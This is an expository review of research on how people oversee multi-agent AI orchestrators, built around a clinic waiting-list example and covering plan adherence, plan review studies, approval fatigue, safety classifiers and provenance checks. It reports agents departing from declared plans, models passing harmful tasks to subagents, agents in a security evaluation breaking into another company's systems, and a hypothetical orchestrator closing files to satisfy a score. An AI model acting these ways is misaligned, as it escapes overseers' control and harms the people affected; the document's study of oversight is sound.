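Some of the loss happens without any handoff. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had a model write a plan, then gave it to an agent running on the same model. The agent chose each action after seeing the result of the last, as agents ordinarily do. The plan was in its context, but nothing forced the agent to follow it.

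A program then compared the plan with the trace. It discarded the parts of the plan that didn't describe an action, matched each remaining step to what the agent did, and passed the run only if every step appeared in the declared order. The agent could take other actions between these steps.

| Benchmark | Runs that kept to the plan, across three models |
|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 21.5–27.4% |
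| Mind2Web (tasks on websites) | 28.2–44.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 12.1–25.4% |
| WebArena (tasks on simulated websites) | 42.2–67.9% |

(The abstract gives a range of 22–45% for the first three, which leaves out the lowest result.) Agents followed longer plans less often. In ALFWorld, they followed 36.5–49.6% of plans with four or five steps, but only 4.8–21.4% of plans with six or seven.

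These rates are rough. Two people judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs, and the program's agreement with them was low (kappas of 0.31 and 0.34). The two people agreed with each other hardly more (0.35), so it seems hard to tell whether an agent followed its plan. Some departures from the plan are also sensible, such as not searching the second cupboard after finding the missing cup in the first.

Oota and colleagues also built software that carries out each kind of plan as written. With it, DeepSeek-V4's success rate in ALFWorld rose from 0.48 to 0.92 using a method that tries several plans and keeps the best result. When the software held the same model to a single fixed plan, the rate was 0.56, so most of the gain probably didn't come from following a plan more closely. On software repair, a fixed plan made almost no difference (0.37 against 0.36), while a method that divides the task into subgoals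 reached 0.44.

How good a plan looked was also a poor guide to whether it would succeed. A model graded how well the ALFWorld plans suited the task, and the correlation between the grade and success never exceeded 0.18, though a person might grade plans better than this model did.

The agents in this study departed from plans available to them, and an orchestrator could do the same with a plan a person has approved. Suppose the clinic manager approves four steps: sort the patients by waiting time, note who has waited over 30 weeks, decide whom to treat, and book them. If the orchestrator skips the second step and books 40 routine patients, the manager will receive the same table of appointments as if the orchestrator had considered the long waits and still chosen those 40.

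## Studies of people who review plans

Plan review protects the clinic manager only if the manager recognises a misreading when it appears in the plan. Few studies test this directly, but several show how well people judge plans, what they change in them and how closely they read them.

### Judging a plan before it runs

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, gave 248 people six everyday tasks and an agent running on GPT-3.5. The agent wrote a plan in numbered steps, then turned each main step into one action in a simulated environment. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct the agent's actions as it worked, some could do both, and some neither.

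Three of the model's plans were good and three had flaws. The researchers scored each plan from 1 to 5 and asked participants whether they trusted it to produce a correct outcome. The table compares two groups, both of which left the actions to the agent. The trust column covers people who could not edit the plan. Its values are calculated from the study's figures on how often trust matched a plan's quality.

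| Task | Score of the model's plan | Trusted the plan | Correct results, no editing | Correct results, editing allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency trades | 2 | 89% | 0% | 10% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3 | 79% | 78% | 66% |
| Book a television repair | 3 | 90% | 44% | 36% |
| Change an alarm | 5 | 94% | 95% | 75% |
| Book return flights | 5 | 87% | 98% | 92% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% | 3% |

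People trusted the flawed plans 86% of the time on average, and the good ones 87%. The clearest failure was the currency task, where the plan put both trades into one step, so the agent made only one of them and every unedited run failed. Trust in the credit card plan was more reasonable than its score suggests, since the plan worked in 78% of runs.

Letting people edit plans significantly improved the results of the currency task and worsened those of the alarm task. It also slightly lowered the average quality of the plans, partly because three of the six plans already had the top score, so edits could lower their scores but not raise them. Participants who could edit reported more mental effort, time pressure and frustration, and less confidence in the plan.

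For the trip to Japan, the plan was fine, but the agent usually picked an itinerary that didn't match the request, so reviewing the plan could not have prevented the error. When people could correct the agent's actions, the share of correct results rose from 6% to 23%.

This is good evidence that people struggle to spot flaws in a tidy plan, but the flaws were mostly mechanical and the requests were clear. Participants could check each plan against a written task description, while the clinic manager would have to check a plan against a wish nobody has written down. That might be easier if the manager has firm views and harder if not.

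### Planning together in Magentic-UI

Microsoft researchers adapted Magentic-One in *Magentic-UI* (2025) so that a person can plan with the orchestrator. The orchestrator proposes a list of steps and names the agent responsible for each. The person can accept the plan, edit its steps or ask for a new plan, and work starts only after they accept.

The researchers used simulated users to measure the value of human help on 162 questions from the GAIA benchmark. The agents, running on GPT-4o, answered 30.3% correctly on their own. Their accuracy rose to 42.6% with help from a simulated user running on o4-mini, a stronger model, and to 51.9% when the simulated user ran on GPT-4o but had a human-written solution plan for each question.

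These gains don't show how much plan review contributed. The simulated user commented on plans, but it also helped when the agents got stuck and supplied an answer if they finished without one. The simulated user with the solution plans supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks. Those plans were close to an answer key, which a person reviewing a plan for a vague request wouldn't have.

The researchers also watched 12 people use the system for an hour each, on tasks such as ordering a pizza and comparing aquarium tickets. Seven edited plans before the system started work, usually to add personal preferences. So people use plan review to say what they want, at least when the task is familiar and they have just been shown how.

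Participants noticed some of the agent's choices only later. One participant found that the agent had assumed they didn't live in Washington State, which affected the ticket price. Another noticed that the agent was taking prices from an unofficial website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." Five participants wanted the system to ask more questions when a task was underspecified. One suggested that, for a restaurant recommendation, it could ask about the budget and whether the person was vegan.

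With no comparison group and no planted misreadings, the study can't tell us how many wrong interpretations people would catch.

### What a goal hierarchy would show the clinic manager

A long plan can hide an important choice among routine steps. *OrchVis* (Zhou, 2025) proposes solving this by showing people goals before procedures. The orchestrator turns a request into a hierarchy of goals. For a trip to San Francisco, the top level contains a flight, a hotel and an itinerary. The lower levels stay collapsed unless the person expands them. Before work starts, the person can edit any goal, its constraints or its subgoals.

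Zhou separates goals, such as having a confirmed ticket under $400, from tasks, such as searching for flights, much as HTN planning does. OrchVis also hides the assignment of tasks to agents by default.

At the clinic, the top-level goal would probably be something like "Waiting list shorter by 1 June". Closing 25 files is a means to that goal, so it would probably appear in a collapsed subgoal or in the hidden workflow. The manager would see it only by expanding the hierarchy, or if the orchestrator made "Inactive files closed" a top-level goal. Even then, the manager might take the label to mean tidying up.

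The top level could distinguish readings A and B more clearly. If the goal said "No more than 60 names on the list" rather than "Waiting list shorter", a manager who cared about long waits might notice the emphasis on names and edit it.

OrchVis also checks whether the agents have achieved each goal. A program counts how many hard constraints (requirements) and soft constraints (preferences) the result satisfies, and calculates

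S = (hard constraints satisfied / all hard constraints) + λ × (soft constraints satisfied / all soft constraints),

where λ sets the weight of the preferences. Suppose the clinic's hard constraints are that the list has fewer than 100 names and that existing appointments stay unchanged. Readings A, B and C all satisfy both. Now add a soft constraint that nobody on the list has waited over 30 weeks. Reading A leaves 20 such patients and reading B leaves 10, so both fail. Reading C would pass if the 25 closed files happened to include all 20 of those patients, and it would get the highest score without the clinic treating anyone.

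The manager could prevent this by adding a constraint against closing files, but would first have to think of it. Zhou hasn't tested whether people think of such constraints. The paper describes a design and leaves user studies to future work.

### How developers plan with coding agents

Software developers have more practice at reviewing agents' plans than most people. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers about how they oversee coding agents. Thirteen of the developers had at least seven years of programming experience.

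Many of these developers did much of the planning themselves. They drafted plans with the agent, questioned its choices and sometimes wrote the central piece of code before handing over the rest. They also split large jobs into small pieces they could test separately. One developer said the agent had few ways to go wrong when a function's inputs and outputs were already fixed.

When people break a goal into steps themselves, they also make more of the choices about what it means. A clinic manager might first ask for the waiting list sorted by length of wait, and see the 20 long waits before saying whom to book. But this takes time and some idea of where the important choices are, and a manager who delegates the whole job may have neither.

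Developers reported that plans with too little detail led agents to misinterpret goals and overlook constraints. One gave the example of a journey from X to Y with a break at T. An agent given only that plan would write code that stops at T, while a good programmer would also let the user set the length of the break. Developers found it hard to know in advance how much they had to spell out. One felt obliged to specify the programming language even when it seemed obvious.

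Some of their habits would let a misreading go unnoticed. Several treated the plan as a reliable account of what the agent had done, although the agents that Oota and colleagues tested often departed from their plans. Others trusted the agent when they lacked the knowledge to check its work, for example when it used an unfamiliar code library. One gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident if they agreed, although two agents can misread a prompt in the same way, as Kimi Code's subagents might.

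The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company. Because the interviews record only what developers say they do, they can't show how many misreadings the developers' reviews caught.

### What OpenClaw users care about

People outside software firms also delegate work to agents. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 73,093 Reddit posts by people who had used or tried to use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. A language model labelled each post with the main value at stake, the part of the agent it concerned, and whether the user described the value as met.

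The most common values were autonomy (19.9% of posts), dependability (19.8%) and affordability (14.0%). Posts expressing several groups of values were much more likely than posts overall to concern conditions that users set on the work, such as what the agent could spend, which files it could reach and when it had to ask. A manager who shares these priorities might check a plan's cost and its access to patient records but overlook who gets treated.

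Only 493 posts, or 0.7%, mainly concerned how the agent planned, and 81.3% of those described the value as met. This could mean that planning works well, or that users rarely see the choices a plan contains and so don't notice misreadings they might otherwise complain about on Reddit. The posts also come from the people giving instructions, so at the clinic this method would measure the manager's satisfaction but not the patients'.

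Users minded some kinds of oversight much more than others. One kept a standing rule for outgoing messages that "nothing sends without a human" and seemed content with that single decision. Another complained that the agent kept asking permission for steps they had already requested. Ma and colleagues conclude that limits set beforehand and records read afterwards require little effort from users, while requests during the work interrupt them. Users described their value as met in 29.4% of posts whose main outcome was the effort of supervising the agent, compared with 67.7% of posts whose main outcome was how well the agent did the task.

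These are percentages of posts, and one person may have written many of them. Six people who checked 400 posts mostly agreed with the model's labels, but they could see those labels while checking, which may have raised the agreement.

### How often people approve, refuse and interrupt

Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code users, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, found that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%, according to findings reposted by CFA UK, an investment professionals' association. Experienced users also interrupted more often. They seem to have moved from approving each action to stepping in when something looked wrong. Parts of the study reposted by the Greek Courier (2026) include Anthropic's caveat that Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default, so some of the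 change may just be users adjusting the settings to their taste.

Stepping in when something looks wrong works well for a crashed program and badly for a plausible misreading.

On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. But only 13% of its stops were to clarify a vague request, according to Darwin AI, a vendor that summarised the study. In 35% of its stops, it offered a choice between approaches. Some of those choices may have involved values and others only convenience. The most common reason people gave for interrupting was to supply missing technical context (32%).

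By August 2026, Anthropic had found that users approve 97% of requests to run a command or change a file, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. The results of a test with dangerous commands are more worrying. Human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 such commands (13.6%), according to Hyrax, a software vendor that relayed Anthropic's results. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

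Users reject plans far more often, 39% of the time. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully and approve individual requests by reflex. That is plausible and encouraging for plan review, but plans also contain more to disagree with than a single command does, and we can't tell from a rejection what the user objected to. A manager might reject the plan for 40 routine patients because it used the wrong date, then approve a version that corrects the date but keeps the same misreading. We also can't tell from the 39% figure how many of the remaining plans people approved unchanged.

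Anthropic responded to the large number of approval requests by making "auto mode" the default on most subscription plans. In this mode, a model called a classifier sorts actions into safe and dangerous and decides which may go ahead. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the same test. Willison, a programmer who writes about these tools, agrees that this is better than constant confirmation but notes that 11% still get through. Like approvals for individual tools, a classifier does little to distinguish reading A from reading B.

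### Why a manager might approve the wrong plan

A plan can look right because it is well written. In their study, He and colleagues suggest that this explains much of the participants' misplaced trust. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement." A language model can organise a plan just as neatly for a wrong reading of the goal as for the right one, so the manager can't use the plan's neatness to judge whether the reading is right.

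Detail can make the problem worse. A participant in the same study called the plans "far, far too detailed in an unnecessary way", and five of Magentic-UI's 12 users found its plans wordy or complained that single steps combined several ideas. But OrchVis, which removes the detail, could also remove the line about closing files. It therefore matters which details the manager sees, and the orchestrator usually chooses them.

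Fatigue is a known risk, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes people who gradually stop paying attention to what they approve. Reviewing one plan per request is much less tiring than reviewing 50 commands. But a manager who delegates all day will see many plans, and systems such as Agent Framework can prompt for approval again whenever the orchestrator gets stuck.

The hardest case is a manager who has no preference until the results arrive. Participants in the Magentic-UI study pointed out that people are unlikely to anticipate every criterion, and 10 of the 12 changed the plan while the agents were working. A restaurant search is easy to change halfway through, but by the time the clinic manager sees that 20 people are still waiting, the routine patients may already have their appointment letters.

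### Making a misreading easier to see

Designers have proposed several ways to help, but most have little evidence from people behind them.

| What the person gets | At the clinic | Evidence from people |
|---|---|---|
| An editable plan | "Book 40 routine patients" | He and colleagues found mixed results, and *Magentic-UI* users added preferences |
| Control over each action | 40 separate bookings to check | It helped with one of He and colleagues' six tasks, but testers missed most dangerous commands |
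| The top-level goals | "Waiting list shorter by 1 June" | Zhou has not tested it |
| A list of assumptions | "I assumed that fewer names matter more than shorter waits" | Proposed, with an example |
| A trial run | The 40 names and how long each has waited, before any booking | Suggested by a participant and by He and colleagues, who did not test it |
| Alternative readings side by side | 60 names left with 20 long waits, or 90 left with 10 | Not tested in any of the studies above |

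The list of assumptions comes from *SPEAR* (2026), which sets out principles for working with agents. In its example, an agent booking a flight to a conference states its provisional criteria, including which airports count as close enough. The user replies that JFK is fine if it saves at least $100, and the agent revises its criteria before booking. The user may not have thought of that threshold before seeing the agent's assumption.

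*SPEAR*'s approach still depends on the user seeing what an assumption implies. "I assumed that fewer names matter more" is easy to accept in a hurry. Showing the alternatives with their consequences would make it harder to miss. The orchestrator could write:

> I can use the 40 extra hours in two ways. Booking 40 routine patients leaves 60 people on the list, including all 20 who have waited over 30 weeks. Booking 10 complex patients leaves 90, including 10 of those 20. Which would you prefer? I won't close any files unless you tell me to.

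This takes less time to read than most plans, and a manager without a settled preference gets the facts to form one. But it works only if the orchestrator has thought of both readings, and asking this way about every small ambiguity would soon bring back the fatigue. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a workflow that limits the questions. Before carrying out a plan, the agent reviews it for ambiguities. If a choice with serious consequences is still open, the agent asks about it before starting any work that depends on the answer.

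Another option is to make corrections easier. *AgentClick* (2026) adds a review screen to coding agents, where people can change one part of a plan and give a reason. Its developers demonstrated it on three tasks. At the clinic, a reason such as "book these ten first, since they've waited longest" could give the orchestrator more information about the goal than the edit alone.

Recent experiments have focused on permission to act. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) studies rules people write for an assistant, using 11 actions the assistant's work requires and seven that go too far. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for.

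*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an experiment in which 80 volunteers approved or denied an agent's actions using one of four screens. Two of the screens contained the same facts, one arranged chronologically and the other around the cumulative consequences of the agent's actions. Researchers could run a similar experiment on plans, using the clinic's plan for 40 routine patients. Everyone would get the full waiting list, but only half would see a note next to the plan pointing out that it leaves all 20 of the longest waits in place. The difference in approvals would show whether people miss a misreading because they lack the facts or because nobody has pointed out what the facts mean.

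## Whether oversight should concentrate on the decomposition step

People can check an agent system at many points, but a manager who spends ten minutes on the orchestrator's plan has ten minutes less for the workers' results. People often miss what is wrong with a plan, but they miss problems elsewhere too, so the case for checking plans most closely depends on whether the same effort prevents more damage there than at any other point.

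### The case for concentrating on the plan

Decomposition is often the last point where the whole goal and the whole plan appear together. *The Orchestration of Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an orchestration layer with a planning unit, which decides which tasks to do and in what order, and a policy unit, which adds rules about how to do them. In its lending example, the planning unit assigns data extraction and credit scoring to workers. Someone who checked only the extraction could spot a wrong income figure, but couldn't tell whether the lender wanted to approve more people or lose less money.

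A mistake in the decomposition also spreads further than a worker's mistake. A worker that books the wrong patient gets one appointment wrong, but if the orchestrator chooses reading A when the manager wanted B, all 40 appointments are wrong even though every worker did its job properly.

The mistake is easy to fix before work starts. Changing "40 routine patients" to "10 complex patients" takes a minute. Once the letters have gone out, somebody has to phone 40 people and cancel.

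Some harm also comes from how subtasks combine. Suppose the orchestrator splits reading C among three workers. One returns the names of 25 people who didn't answer a letter, another looks up the code for an inactive file, and the last applies that code to a list of 25 files. All three jobs are routine, and no worker can see that together they drop people who may never have received the letter. Ferreira argues more generally that multi-agent systems add risks "not reducible to the behavior of any one agent".

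Some experimental evidence supports watching the delegating agent, although it comes from openly harmful requests, not vague ones. In *Delegated Misalignment*, Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave six models 49 such tasks, first alone and then in pairs, where one copy could delegate to another that saw only the instruction it was given. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fully carried out 20% of the tasks alone and 4% as a pair, while DeepSeek-V3.2 went from 31% to 78%. Claude's delegating copy usually refused or removed the harmful part, whereas DeepSeek's usually passed it on. The researchers suggest that the delegating agent is "the critical control point".

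### Setting the terms before the agent plans

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) makes a philosophical argument for moving oversight earlier still. It starts from the problem with what it calls reactive oversight, in which a person watches an agent's actions and steps in when something looks wrong. If the agent takes dozens of small actions an hour, approving each one defeats the purpose of having an agent. Reviewing overall patterns later is less work, but the harm may already have happened.

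Their example is an agent that handles correspondence for a professor who leads a research group. Over a week it declines several meetings, each for a sensible reason, such as a slot that is already taken. Most of the people it turns away are students, because they tend to ask at short notice. The professor cares about supervising students and would object to the pattern, but no single refusal reveals it. The clinic's 40 bookings have the same problem.

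Baum and colleagues explain this by distinguishing proximal from distal reasons. A proximal reason bears on one action, such as a slot being free. A distal reason is a plan, value or duty behind many actions, such as the professor's commitment to her students. An agent "tracks" a reason if a change in the reason would change its behavior. That suggests a test for the clinic's orchestrator. If it plans for 40 routine patients whether or not the manager has told it to put long waits first, it isn't tracking that priority.

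Under anticipatory oversight, a person writes down the important distal reasons before the agent starts. Baum and colleagues call the result a normative agenda and list four kinds of content. The clinic entries are invented.

| Part of the agenda | What it settles | Possible entry for the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | What to pursue, and what comes first in a conflict | Shorten the list, but deal with waits over 30 weeks first |
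| Authorisation boundaries | What the agent may and may not do | Book extra sessions, but never close a file |
| Considerations | Values and duties for cases the rules don't settle | Someone who didn't reply may not have received the letter |
| Escalation triggers | When to hand control back to a person | Ask if a plan leaves anyone waiting over 30 weeks |

With this agenda, the orchestrator would no longer have to choose among A, B and C when it received the manager's six-word message. But the last entry is a mistake. The extra hours cover only 10 of the 20 complex patients, so every permitted plan leaves someone waiting over 30 weeks, and the orchestrator would always stop to ask. The manager might discover this only after using the agenda.

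Baum and colleagues expect such gaps. They describe a cycle in which a person writes the agenda, the agent works under it, and the person inspects the results and revises the agenda. Inspection can also reveal preferences the person never wrote down. A clinic manager with no settled view about long waits might form one after seeing three months of extra sessions go to routine patients.

Anticipatory oversight doesn't replace reactive oversight, because the escalation triggers determine when a person steps in. It also differs from plan review, since Baum and colleagues place planning and decomposition after the agent has started working under the agenda. A company that approved every plan but never told its orchestrator what mattered would still be practicing reactive oversight, though earlier than usual. Their argument therefore supports influencing how the orchestrator interprets requests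 more than it supports having a person read each decomposition.

They also use the agenda to decide who must answer for harm. A person whose role required her to guard against a harm owes an explanation to those affected, even if she took every reasonable precaution. She may still not be to blame, because she may have a good justification or excuse. At the clinic, a patient still waiting after 40 weeks could ask the manager why others went first, and it would not be enough for the manager to say that the orchestrator decided.

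The proposal requires that the agenda preserve reasons and exceptions, that the person be able to compare it with the agent's record, and that revisions reach the agent reliably. Baum and colleagues think present systems probably don't meet these requirements, and conclude that if high-risk agents need this kind of oversight, their deployment should wait. They also warn that agendas and inspections could become a formality that satisfies a regulator without changing anything. Their account is philosophical rather than experimental, and it leaves out questions of responsibility that arise among several agents. It therefore doesn't settle how much of the agenda an orchestrator should pass on to its workers.

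### An illustration with 20 workers

The case for plan review depends on how many subtasks are spoiled by misread requests compared with execution errors, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. An orchestrator gives one subtask to each of 20 workers. It has a 10% chance of misreading the request, which would spoil all 20 subtasks, and each worker has a 5% chance of spoiling its own. On average, misreading spoils 0.10 × 20 = 2 subtasks, and execution errors spoil about 0.05 × 20 = 1.

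Suppose a person has time either to review the plan or to check five workers. If misreadings of the goal ruin two subtasks on average, a plan review that catches half of the misreadings saves 0.5 × 2 = 1 subtask on average. If each worker has a 5% chance of error, checking five workers and catching half of their errors saves 5 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.125 subtasks, one-eighth as many.

It would still come out ahead with a much less alert reviewer. If the reviewer catches a share *q* of misreadings, plan review saves 2*q*. That equals 0.125 when *q* is 6.25%, so a reviewer who caught one misreading in 16 would do as much good with the plan as with the five workers. (Counting a subtask with both faults only once lowers this to about 5.9%.)

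Much of this advantage comes from assuming that a misreading spoils everything and that reviewing a plan takes no longer than checking five workers. If reviewing a plan took as long as checking all 20 workers, the alternative would save 0.5 and the break-even catch rate would be 25%.

The model also doesn't imply that all the effort should go to the plan. If each further review caught half of the remaining misreadings, a second would save 0.5, a third 0.25 and a fourth 0.125, so the fourth would save no more than checking five workers. In practice the returns would probably fall faster, because a second reviewer is likely to miss much of what the first missed.

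Two changes make the model more realistic. A share *r* of misreadings may arise only when the orchestrator replans, after the review, in which case plan review saves 2*q*(1 − *r*). Checking the workers may also reveal a misreading. If the five checks together have a chance *s* of doing so in time to redo everything, they save 0.125 + 2*s*.

| Assumptions | Saved by plan review that catches half | Saved by checking five workers | Break-even catch rate for plan review |
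|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1 | 0.125 | 6.25% |
| Half of misreadings arise on replanning | 0.5 | 0.125 | 12.5% |
| Worker checks have a 10% chance of revealing a misreading | 1 | 0.325 | 16.25% |
| Both changes | 0.5 | 0.325 | 32.5% |

With both changes, the reviewer has to catch about a third of the misreadings in the original plan. That is hard if people are as bad at telling flawed plans from good ones as the participants in He and colleagues' study were.

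The result is also sensitive to *s*. If half of misreadings arise on replanning and plan review catches half of the rest, checking workers does as well as plan review once *s* reaches 18.75%. Five independent checks would reach that level if each had about a 4% chance of revealing the misreading. But the checks probably aren't independent, because all five briefs contain the same reading. If the checker compares each result only with its brief, *s* is close to zero, however many workers are checked.

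### The case against

In the model, decomposition happens once and perhaps again after a setback, but some orchestrators make new choices throughout the work. In *HTN-Orchestrate*, a local orchestrator writes new instructions each time it sends out workers, based on what earlier workers reported. If time runs out, it returns the findings it can support along with any gaps, and the Planner uses them to decide how to continue. Deciding whether a gap matters can require another judgment about the goal. At the clinic, a worker might run out of time before finding out how long the complex patients had waited, and the Planner might decide it didn't need that information.

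In *ODSA* (2026), one model, the orchestrator, directs fresh copies of itself. It chooses an action, reads the solutions the copies return, and chooses again until it accepts one. Because the orchestrator doesn't begin with a complete plan, a person could approve only the first action in advance and would have to follow the conversation to see later changes of direction.

Even a complete, approved plan may not bind the agent, as Oota and colleagues' experiments showed.

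Relying on the orchestrator also makes it a single point of failure. In Ying and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5 fully carried out 22% of the harmful tasks alone, but 61% when it took instructions from a more permissive agent. The same study gives a reason to keep a second line of defence. When the workers had tools, the researchers credited Claude's good record to the worker's refusals. No single safeguard was enough either. One meant to make agents accountable cut DeepSeek's harmful delegation from 65% to 6%, but raised the share of tasks GPT-5 fully carried out from 37% to 53%. (That share counts any instruction the worker followed completely, so it may include some that the delegating agent had already made harmless.)

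A human reviewer can be a single point of failure too. If everyone who works from the plan assumes the reviewer checked it carefully, a hurried approval could do more harm than no review.

Some harmful conduct doesn't begin with a plan that a person could have reviewed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents in a security evaluation broke into another company's systems in July, taking actions "that no human directed". The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but one became a coordinator and assigned tasks to others, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report published by the AI evaluation group METR.

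### Giving workers the request and a way to ask

Several designs keep a check at the top and add others further down. The simplest design gives workers the person's own words. Each worker in *ODSA* sees the whole problem as well as its instruction, while a verifier sees only the problem and the proposed solution. At the clinic, such a verifier would compare the 40 bookings with the manager's request, "Cut our waiting list by summer", without having read the orchestrator's brief, so the brief's wording couldn't influence it. But the request is vague, so the verifier might accept any of the three readings.

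The experiments on delegation come close to testing the effect of showing workers the original request, but they don't isolate it. Ruan and colleagues' subagents had the original question throughout one benchmark, while Ying and colleagues withheld the original task from every subordinate. Repeating either experiment with the original request shown to half of the workers would measure the effect directly. For now, the case for passing the request on rests mainly on the earlier point about lost information, and adding six words to a brief takes almost no effort. Pitre and colleagues' debates are a reason not to expect too much from passing it on.

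Workers can also send questions back to the agent above them. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), a benchmark in which agents with different roles handle office work, identifies missing information as a recurring cause of failed delegation. An agent that receives an incomplete request either asks for clarification or stalls. Asking is clearly better if the agent above has the answer, but more communication between agents produced small gains in Lin and colleagues' tests and mixed results in Stojanovska and colleagues' tests.

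Letting the worker ask questions wouldn't help much under reading A, because that brief leaves nothing unclear. The worker would also need either the manager's message or an instruction to report facts that might change the plan, such as a group of patients who have waited over 30 weeks.

*ScopeAct* (2026), a system that operates mobile phones, interrupts a subgoal and returns to the planning agent when the worker signals that it needs to, or after 12 actions if it doesn't. When all the subgoals are finished, the planning agent compares the state of the phone with the person's original instruction and adds subgoals for anything still missing.

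At the clinic, that last step could catch a plan that left out the deadline. It would be less likely to catch a misreading, because the agent making the comparison also interpreted the instruction. The 12-action limit wouldn't help either if closing the 25 files took only five actions.

### Tracing each action to the request

In July 2026, she and colleagues tested a more systematic check called ProvenanceGuard. It borrows from provenance analysis, which traces data back to its sources. Before an agent uses a tool that changes something, such as one that sends email, the guard looks for support for the action in the user's request, the tool's documentation and the results of earlier actions.

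It works in three stages. The guard first asks whether the tool suits the current subtask. It then checks whether the details, such as an amount or a recipient, come from the request or from earlier results. It doesn't apply this test to text the agent is supposed to compose, such as the body of an email. Finally, it asks whether the context supports only one action. If *t* is the tool, *a* its details and *s* the subtask, the proposed action passes this last stage only if

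there is no (*t′*, *a′*) ≠ (*t*, *a*) such that Admissible(*t′*, *a′*, *s*).

An action is admissible if it would pass the first two stages. The model that looks for alternatives isn't given the proposed action, so that it doesn't rationalise the agent's choice. If the model finds more than one admissible action, the guard blocks the proposal, and the system can ask the user.

The researchers compared the guard with simply asking a model whether each action matched the request. They used 11 models and two benchmarks. Most of the misaligned runs from Agent-SafetyBench involved underspecified requests, while those from WorkBench involved a wider mix of mistakes.

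| | Simply asking a model | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned runs missed, Agent-SafetyBench | 44.3% | 2.1% |
| Misaligned runs missed, WorkBench | 32.4% | 18.7% |
| Aligned runs interrupted, Agent-SafetyBench | 10.9% | 14.5% |
| Successful runs interrupted, WorkBench | 31.2% | 13.0% |

The first row is strong evidence that a structured check can catch an agent acting on an unjustified reading of a vague request. The third row is weaker evidence because there were only 34 aligned runs. On WorkBench, the guard didn't help every model detect mistakes. With the guard, GPT-5 missed 7.4% of misaligned runs, compared with 2.3% without it, but interrupted far fewer successful runs (13.2% against 45.2%). The guard costs about one cent per case on average, compared with 0.3 cents for simply asking.

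For an orchestrator, the biggest limitation is that the guard takes the subtask *s* from the agent's own plan. If *s* is "shorten the list", booking 40 patients, booking 10 and closing 25 files are all admissible, so the guard should block whichever one the agent proposes. If *s* is "book the 40 routine patients referred earliest", only one of them is admissible, and the guard lets it through. Because the misreading is already in *s*, the guard may not catch it even with access to the manager's message. She et al. acknowledge that an action can fit a misaligned plan and still be wrong.

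They considered having the guard break down the request itself, but decided this would add delay and might make it reject good plans. A system could have the guard do this once per request instead of once per action, and consult the manager if the two breakdowns differed in who got treated. That would check the decomposition directly, though two models could easily make the same mistake.

The experiments also used single agents on short runs, averaging about two steps. Neither benchmark recorded the agents' plans, so the researchers had GPT-5 reconstruct them from the actions. The results therefore don't show how the guard would handle a real orchestrator's plan and a long chain of briefs.

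### Recording assumptions and pausing before irreversible steps

The orchestrator could attach a list of its assumptions, like the one in *SPEAR*, to each worker's brief as well as giving it to the manager. A worker that found the 20 long waits would then know which assumption they were relevant to. The manager could use the list afterwards to revise the standing instructions, as Baum and colleagues suggest for agendas.

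The evidence for this comes more from examples, such as the brief that turned a novel into a film, than from measurements. Also, an orchestrator can record only the assumptions it identifies, and MetaGPT's "Anything UNCLEAR" field has the same limit.

Pausing before an irreversible step doesn't require the orchestrator to identify its own assumptions. Such a pause, like the tool approvals in Agent Framework, could keep the system from acting on reading C, even if closing files entered the plan only during replanning.

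Anthropic's testers let most dangerous commands through at such pauses, which is discouraging, but the timing and content of a pause could make a difference. A booking is easy to cancel until the patient receives a letter. If the harness held all 40 letters and paused once, rather than at each letter, it could show the manager the whole batch alongside the people still waiting, including the 20 who had waited over 30 weeks. The manager would then see the effect of the interpretation while it was still easy to reverse, even if nobody had noticed the misreading in the plan.
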